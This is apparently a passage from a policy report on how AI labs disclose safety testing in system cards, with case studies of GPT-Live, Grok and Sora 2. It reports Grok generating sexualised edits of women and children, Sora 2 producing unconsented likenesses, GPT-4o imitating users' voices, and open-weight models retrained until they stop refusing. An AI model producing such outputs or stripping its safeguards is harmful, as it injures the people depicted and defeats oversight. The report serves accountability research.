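The next table shows average scores for seven developers. The last two columns differ because the final one also includes environmental impact, financial costs and working conditions.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Privacy | Average of these four | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.65 | 1.30 |
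| Cohere (Canada) | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Mistral (France) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Meta's overall average for disclosure is far higher than OpenAI's, but nearly all of the difference comes from environmental reporting. The two companies score almost the same on the four topics closest to a societal impact assessment. Meta's thorough older reports also raise its average. The researchers finished collecting reports in October 2025, so none of these scores cover the past year's models.

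Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other institutions have used the broader Foundation Model Transparency Index to score developers on 100 indicators. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Stricter scoring may explain some of that fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers added new indicators that year and raised the standard for several existing ones.

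Comparisons within a single edition avoid this problem. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that neither company shared any information about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. All 13 companies shared little or nothing about the societal impact of building and releasing their models.

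### What outsiders can add

Outside researchers have covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly than developers have. With voice and vision models, they have compared the advice that speakers with different accents receive and measured how precisely models can work out where a photograph was taken. They can do this without a lab's help by sending a recording or picture to a released model and examining the reply.

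Outsiders are less able to study what happens inside the company. Only OpenAI can count how often its safeguards cut off a harmless conversation, or how many people asked for a custom voice and were refused. Reuel and colleagues make the same point about labour and financial costs, where outsiders depend on the developer for the facts. Outsiders also tend to test popular models, mostly American and Chinese ones, so a little-used voice model may get no independent testing.

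### What developers give as their reasons

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One person from a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said testing for sensitive content was a high priority, but called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another interviewee said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

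Other interviewees described practical problems, such as too few staff and a lack of meaningful tests for most societal harms. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, but they are still useful evidence because people have little reason to invent unflattering explanations for their own industry's behaviour.

Concern for its reputation may also help explain what OpenAI chose to measure in GPT-Live. News outlets report on an assistant that encourages self-harm, but they usually don't cover one that mishears Nigerian callers slightly more often than other callers.

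### GPT-4o and GPT-Live compared

The GPT-Live card is only five pages long but contains 56 safety scores across eight categories, including scores for the older models. The table shows how its coverage of voice-related harms differs from that of the GPT-4o card.

| Harm | GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-Live-1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a voice | Number (classifier precision and recall) | Words only (policy-compliant in red teaming) |
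| Naming a speaker | Number (refusals and correct answers) | Words only (listed as a red-teaming topic) |
| Guessing traits from a voice | Number (one combined score) | Words only (listed as a red-teaming topic) |
| Working less well for some accents | Number (four tests with 27 voices) | Absent |
| Persuasion | Number (effect compared with human speakers) | Words only ("scams and manipulation" listed as a topic) |
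| Emotional reliance | Words only (testers' remarks) | Number (two tests) |

Even the entries marked "words only" differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI reported an outcome for voice copying, but for speaker identification it said only that red teamers had looked into it and didn't specify whether this was among the problems it fixed.

Without a published refusal rate for GPT-Live, readers can't tell whether it does worse than GPT-4o, which refused to name speakers in 98% of the cases where it should have. If GPT-Live refused in only 90%, it would fail five times as often, and OpenAI could still have written the same sentence about its red teaming.

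OpenAI also disclosed some information outside the card, so someone who read only the card would underestimate the safeguards. The card doesn't mention preset voices, which OpenAI described at launch. IT Brief UK reported OpenAI's statement along with new protections for teenagers, including parental controls over voice access. OpenAI later added news of the audio watermark to its launch announcement.

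The newer card is better in other ways. OpenAI drew some of its prompts from real conversations, published a score that had fallen, and replaced testers' remarks about emotional attachment with a repeatable test.

The lack of results by accent is the hardest omission to defend because it affects so many people. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1.1 to developers in November, it said the model recognised letters and digits more reliably, according to 凤凰网. Spelled-out names and email addresses had caused many of the failures in independent tests of older voice models. Results for each accent would show whether the callers who most need this improvement benefit from it.

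OpenAI still writes long cards. Its card for GPT-6 Astra, published eight weeks after GPT-Live's, runs to more than 70 pages. About 50 cover alignment (whether the model behaves as people intend) and monitorability (whether people can detect misbehaviour, for example from the model's written reasoning), while about one covers vision. The thin coverage of voice and images therefore seems to reflect OpenAI's priorities more than a general move towards shorter cards.

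### Relying on earlier cards

One argument for a short system card is that an earlier card already covers the same safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*, which introduced GPT-5.1, described GPT-5.1's safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5.2's measures the same way and referred readers to both earlier cards.

Using one model's safety results for another is sound when the models are alike. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. It tests the Pro version separately where the extra computing power could materially change a risk. This approach seems reasonable, and readers can see what OpenAI assumed.

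GPT-5.5's safety training applies only to the work it does when GPT-Live passes it a question. GPT-Live does the listening and speaking, and tests of a text model can't show whether GPT-Live will copy a caller's voice. GPT-4o's results are also a weak substitute for testing GPT-Live, which is a different model.

The GPT-Live card includes a good example of a justified omission. OpenAI did not test whether the GPT-Live models could help improve AI, explaining that they were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. A weaker model is unlikely to be better at AI research. The same reasoning would not justify omitting a test of speaker identification, because a less intelligent model may well be worse at refusing to identify speakers.

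When system cards refer back to earlier cards, small declines can also add up without being reported. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that it had evaluated vision and found no additional risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the requests it should, and each of the next five versions does one percentage point worse. A lab might consider each change too small to mention, but the failure rate would have risen from 2% to 7%.

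The problem can involve more than one company. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that Nvidia built its voice model PersonaPlex, which anyone can download, on Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Tests of Moshi alone could not show how Nvidia's changes affected its safeguards.

Inheritance can therefore justify omitting a second description of a shared safeguard or a capability test for a clearly weaker model, but not omitting behaviour that a new voice model could have changed.

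### Frequent releases

Labs now replace models faster than they can repeat their slowest tests. Red teamers worked on GPT-4o for nearly four months before OpenAI published its system card. GPT-Live-1 was the default voice model for paying users for 14 weeks before GPT-Live-1.1 replaced it. If OpenAI had started an equally long red-teaming exercise on the day GPT-Live-1 launched, most of the people it was meant to protect would have moved to another model before it finished.

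Studies of people take even longer. It would make little sense to repeat a four-week trial of emotional dependence, or a persuasion survey with thousands of participants, for every minor update. A lab could reasonably publish such a study once per model generation and explain what has changed since.

Automated tests don't have this problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model GPT-6.1 Terra, came out less than eight weeks after the original card. It covers vision, attempts to defeat the safeguards, health and several other topics from that card, and adds another mental health test. OpenAI could similarly reuse the speaker identification prompts it built for GPT-4o, which it presumably still has.

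A lab can also release a model first and add to the card afterwards, so a tight schedule can excuse a delay but is a poor reason never to publish a result. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026 with information about safeguards for developers. The same approach would suit custom voices, which OpenAI began offering with GPT-Live-1 two months after publishing that model's card.

### Secrecy about weaknesses

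Some details would help attackers. If a lab published the exact request that makes a model imitate a caller, fraudsters could use it until the lab fixed the fault. They could also use the similarity score at which a classifier rejects a voice, by adjusting an imitation until it passed.

Publishing a failure rate reveals much less, because someone who learns that a model names speakers in 2% of tests still has to work out which requests succeed. The figure could help a stalker choose a model with a 30% failure rate over one with a 2% rate, but the stalker could also discover the difference by trying both. A hospital or school choosing a voice assistant is much less likely to run its own tests, so it probably gains more from publication than the stalker does.

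The case for secrecy is especially weak when a lab has found nothing wrong. OpenAI could have disclosed how many attempts were behind its reassuring finding on voice cloning without exposing any known weakness, and doing so would have made the finding more convincing.

The developers whom Reuel and colleagues quote do not give security as their reason for withholding information. Security can justify withholding working attacks and safeguard settings, and sometimes delaying a score until the lab has fixed a serious fault, but it rarely justifies withholding the number of prompts used in a test.

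### Cost and reputation

New tests can take a lot of time and money to develop and run. One of the interviewees called designing new evaluation frameworks "incredibly time consuming", and a persuasion experiment also needs thousands of paid participants. Reuel and colleagues warn that stricter reporting requirements could burden small developers and organisations in poorer countries the most. It is reasonable for a university group that releases a speech model not to run a month-long trial.

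Repeating an existing test is much cheaper. At the developer price of GPT-Live's voice layer, a test with 1,000 one-minute prompts would cost:

1,000 × $0.05 = $50

It would cost $1,500 to run 30,000 one-minute conversations, enough for a good chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. That excludes the cost of the more capable model in the background, preparing the audio and checking the results. Even so, cost seems a weak excuse for a company as large as OpenAI.

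Reputational risk is harder to deal with, because disclosing a result can put a company at a disadvantage. Journalists can quote the score of 0.82 that OpenAI published for GPT-Live-1 on emotional reliance, but they have no equivalent figure for a competitor that published none. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency currently depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives.

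Shared tests and a standard reporting form would reduce this disadvantage, since every company's weaknesses would appear side by side. Reuel and colleagues also propose legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith. They acknowledge that public pressure could lead companies to comply only superficially, and that a badly designed test can do harm. For example, a lab might publish a reassuring accent score based on a few easy recordings.

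But that is a reason to publish how a test works along with its result. OpenAI has already gone further for a text model, publishing live measurements of emotional reliance in its *GPT-5.1 System Card*. To report speaker identification, it would have needed to add only one row to GPT-Live's existing tables and a sentence saying how many prompts it used and how it chose them.

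## What can a review before release not show?

A review before release shows how a model responds to the requests its testers thought of making. It can't show how millions of people will use the finished product, what the company will change later, or what other companies will build with it. But some of the best-known failures were much easier to foresee. A simple test could have revealed that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress people. A test could probably also have revealed that OpenAI's Sora 2 would produce some of the unauthorised videos of actors that people later made with it.

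### Harms that need time or many users

Emotional reliance can take months to develop, and GPT-4o's red teamers had less than four months with the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, it said it was starting to measure and monitor users' emotional reliance over the longer term. This is sensible, because no test before release can settle the problem.

Other faults are too rare for testers to find. A dangerous mistake that a voice model makes once in a million conversations would probably not appear in 10,000 test conversations, but it could happen more than a hundred times a week if the model were used as much as ChatGPT.

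Some faults are also hard to imagine in advance, though easy to test for once someone has noticed them. Red teamers showed GPT-4V the flags of several US states and asked which state to move to. The model favoured whichever flag came first. OpenAI expected to discover many more weaknesses of this kind through broad use.

### Who uses the model, and where

Whether an output is harmful can depend on the setting in which it's used, which a lab can guess at before release but can't measure. A fake picture of a politician being arrested may be a joke between friends, but it could mislead voters if it spreads the night before an election. In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI wrote that a proper assessment of disinformation risk would have to consider who was using the model, what was happening at the time, and whether the material stayed inside a closed application or appeared in public.

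### Changes after the card

Less than six months after launching Sora 2, OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on uploading pictures of people. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, but a user can still lie about consent, and the results in the original system card came from a product that mostly blocked such photographs. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026.

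GPT-Live changes in a different way, because OpenAI said it would keep replacing the background model that handles harder questions. Outside developers can change even more, since they can connect GPT-Live-1 to another company's model and set the tone, pace and style of its speech. A developer could give a companion app a doting voice that sounds hurt when the user leaves. OpenAI's emotional reliance scores for ChatGPT would poorly predict how much users would rely on that app emotionally.

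A developer has least control over a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. People can retrain such a model until it stops refusing requests, and leave out any filters and watermarks that the developer runs separately. The developer's card may describe the original model accurately but still mislead someone who uses an altered copy.

### The lab chooses its own tests

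xAI's safety reporting before the Grok scandal shows how much a lab can leave out. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company launched that model in July without a system card. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on 17 November, about six weeks before the scandal.

The card reports that the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 7% and 5% of several thousand harmful text requests in six languages. xAI also tested the model's honesty, its tendency to agree with users and its knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry. But the card has no test of image generation or editing. It mentions a filter for requests involving child sexual abuse material, but gives error rates only for the biology and chemistry filters.

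X, the social network xAI owned, had a separate duty to assess its risks under the EU's Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X has produced three annual reports under that law, and that none of them mentions Grok as a risk. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok because the chatbot was either part of X or closely connected to it.

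These documents covered Grok's knowledge of viruses in detail but not what it would do with a photograph of a schoolgirl.

### Grok and the sexualised pictures

Warnings had already appeared after xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode, in August 2025. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described widespread concern about the generator's lack of guardrails and quoted an early user who said it had undressed an AI-generated model. A risk assessment by the children's organisation Common Sense Media (2026) traced Grok's part in spreading nonconsensual deepfakes back to that summer.

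In late December, users began asking Grok's public account on X to remove the clothes of women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

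The journalists used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed about 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so the images in that total vary widely in severity.

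The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000 in less than two weeks of use. Sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

X reacted within days, but its restrictions were partial:

- On 2 or 3 January, a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported.
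- On 8 January, X limited image creation through the account to paying users.
- In mid-January, X said it had blocked the editing of pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* notes that this applied only where such images were illegal.

The restrictions had some effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to under 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's own website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), wrote that on the morning of 15 January it was reportedly still possible in the UK, France and Belgium to make swimwear pictures of real people.

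Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, acted quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January and opening an investigation a week later. It had the power to investigate how X handled the spread of the pictures, but not the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service, because UK law doesn't generally cover what a chatbot makes for one user in private. By October, Ofcom had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised pictures after users told it the subjects did not consent.

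In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI broke privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought for the harm it could do. The companies disputed this and said they had removed illegal content and limited how people could use Grok. The commissioner had no power to make them comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

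A test before release would almost certainly have caught the basic fault. Users got these pictures with short, plain requests, so a tester with a few photographs would have found the problem in an afternoon. A test could not have predicted the fourteenfold rise in images after Musk's post, but xAI didn't need that forecast to know that a public account on a large social network should not undress children in pictures.

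A test also helps only if the company considers the result a fault. xAI had advertised a mode for sexual content, and X later limited its block to places where the pictures were illegal. This suggests the companies considered at least some of the adult images acceptable. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. More testing might have found more problems than such a small team could fix.

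### Sora 2 and real people's likenesses

OpenAI published much more before releasing Sora 2, and its card directly addressed the harm that followed. In the card of 30 September 2025, OpenAI said it would not support making videos of public figures from text. It also said it would block videos of any real person who had not agreed through "cameo", a feature that let users record their own likeness and control who could use it.

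OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards on thousands of hostile prompts from its red teaming. The safeguards blocked 98.40% of nude or sexual content that used somebody's likeness. But the system card has no score for an ordinary video of a real person who hadn't consented, such as an actor selling insurance. Red teamers examined the use of likenesses, but OpenAI didn't report how often they got past the block.

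Users soon made videos that showed the actor Bryan Cranston and used his voice, while the app was still invite-only. Cranston alerted his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, almost three weeks after the launch, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement, reposted as Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). It said that OpenAI had required consent from the start and regretted these "unintentional generations". OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards.

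Videos of dead people caused a separate dispute. OpenAI allowed them, and users flooded the app with videos of historical figures doing things they would never have done, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article. Bernice King objected to the videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 17 October that OpenAI had paused the videos of King and would let the representatives of other public figures ask for the same. The September card doesn't mention an exception for the dead, so a reader would have expected Sora to block these videos.

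A test could well have caught the Cranston videos. OpenAI could have asked Sora for videos of a few hundred well-known actors, by name and by describing their famous roles, and counted how many of the videos it produced. If OpenAI ran such a test, it should have published the result beside its promise to block real people.

The King videos are different, because OpenAI's policy allowed them. A test of whether Sora followed that policy would have marked them as successes. OpenAI would have learned more before launch by asking the families of a few historical figures what they thought of the policy.

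### Releasing a model in stages

A lab can give a model to a small group first to limit the damage from faults it missed. This worked reasonably well for GPT-4V. Be My Eyes' testers saw the model's invented details become less frequent and less severe during the trial.

Limiting Sora 2 to invited users was less effective, because its videos can harm people who don't use the app. Cranston could appear in a video without having an invitation, and a user could download a video and post it anywhere. A small release still reduces the number of people who can make such videos, but a company has to watch for complaints from people who never signed up, as well as from its users.

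Early access also achieves little if nobody acts on what it reveals. Some of the first people to try Grok Imagine, including xAI employees and selected influencers, saw in August that it lacked restrictions, months before the surge on X.

### Measuring failures in live use

Labs can also measure failures in live use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company did this with A/B tests, giving some users the new model and others the old one and comparing how often each produced a bad reply.

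The results sometimes conflicted with OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed prompts. The offline scores below show the share of acceptable replies in deliberately hard conversations, first for the older model and then for GPT-5.1.

| Model and topic | Offline test | Early live measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812 → 0.785 | Better, with high confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 0.986 → 0.945 | Worse, with low confidence |
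| Thinking, mental health | 0.466 → 0.684 | Slightly better, with low confidence |
| Instant, mental health | 0.944 → 0.883 | Slightly better, with low confidence |

GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests of hard conversations about emotional reliance but better in live use. Both results could be right, since a model may become gentler and more sensible with most users while handling a few extreme conversations less well. Someone who saw only the offline score would have misjudged ordinary use, while the live result alone might have led them to overlook the users most at risk.

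Most of the live results were uncertain because bad replies are rare and the A/B tests were fairly small. Suppose the old model gives a bad reply in 1 conversation in 100,000 and the new one in 1 in 200,000. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a lab would need:

conversations per model = 2.8² × (0.00001 + 0.000005) ÷ (0.00001 − 0.000005)² ≈ 4.7 million

OpenAI could collect that many quickly after a full launch, but not from a small trial beforehand. It said it continued the measurements after release to get more precise results. But every bad reply counted this way has already reached somebody. Live measurement also relies on software to recognise bad replies, so it will miss any harm the software isn't built to detect.

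### Incident reports and updated cards

A public record of failures can help other labs avoid them. The OECD keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is dated 23 January, two weeks after X's first restrictions. That was too late to help Grok's first victims, but a lab about to release an image editor could have used the entry to write a test the same day.

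The OECD's entry describes around three million images as non-consensual, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated the number of sexualised images, some of which may have shown people who asked for the edit themselves. The OECD's summary is labelled as AI-generated, so the original research is a better source for exact figures.

Updated cards can correct errors in a lab's earlier ones. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that an error in the test settings had caused its earlier cards to report refusal results for English prompts only, instead of the six languages the tests were supposed to cover. Readers of those earlier cards had no way to know this, and xAI deserves some credit for admitting it.

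An update is most useful when it appears alongside the change it describes. For Sora, that would have meant publishing a failure rate for uploaded photographs of real people on the day OpenAI began to accept them. For GPT-Live, it would mean repeating at least the main safety tests whenever OpenAI replaces the model in the background.

### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside assessors closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo mainly studies whether models deceive people, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Transluce builds tools for finding unexpected behaviour, so it is probably the best placed of the four to study something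 like emotional reliance.

These specialities suggest that the assessors will focus on loss of control and catastrophic risks. Neither company has presented its arrangement as a check on voice copying, accent bias or deepfakes. OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor, so it could add these topics, but for now it would be a mistake to treat the new arrangements as independent review of a voice model's effects on society.

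Organisations that study those effects usually work without the company's help. Common Sense Media tested Grok as an ordinary user could, and found biased replies and sexually violent language even in "Kids Mode". Such tests happen after release, though, and a company can obstruct them. In Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the research group AlgorithmWatch says that X blocked its work on AI-made sexual images. An assessor with a contract and a right to publish would be harder to shut out.

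### What imperfect reviews have prevented

Early versions of OpenAI's models suggest that a review before release is worthwhile despite these gaps. When testers asked an early GPT-4V to choose between several options and explain its choice, the explanations frequently contained stereotypes. OpenAI used examples from its red teaming to train the model to refuse such requests about people. After further training, GPT-4V also refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's tests.

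GPT-4o improved similarly. Its failures to refuse requests to name a speaker fell from 17% to 2% before release, and OpenAI also found that it imitated users' voices. Without the review, customers would have been the first to discover the imitation, and some would have tried to exploit it.

Nobody can calculate how much harm these changes prevented, because OpenAI hasn't published how often people make such requests. A rough comparison between the two image cases gives some idea of what is at stake. If Grok had blocked sexualised images of women at the 98.4% rate that Sora 2 achieved on its own test, the number left from the estimated 1.8 million would have been:

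1,800,000 × (1 − 0.984) = 28,800

The real number could have been higher because users would have kept trying. Sora's test also covered nudity and sexual content, but not every picture of a woman in a bikini. Even if the filter had worked only half the time, it would have stopped about 900,000 images.
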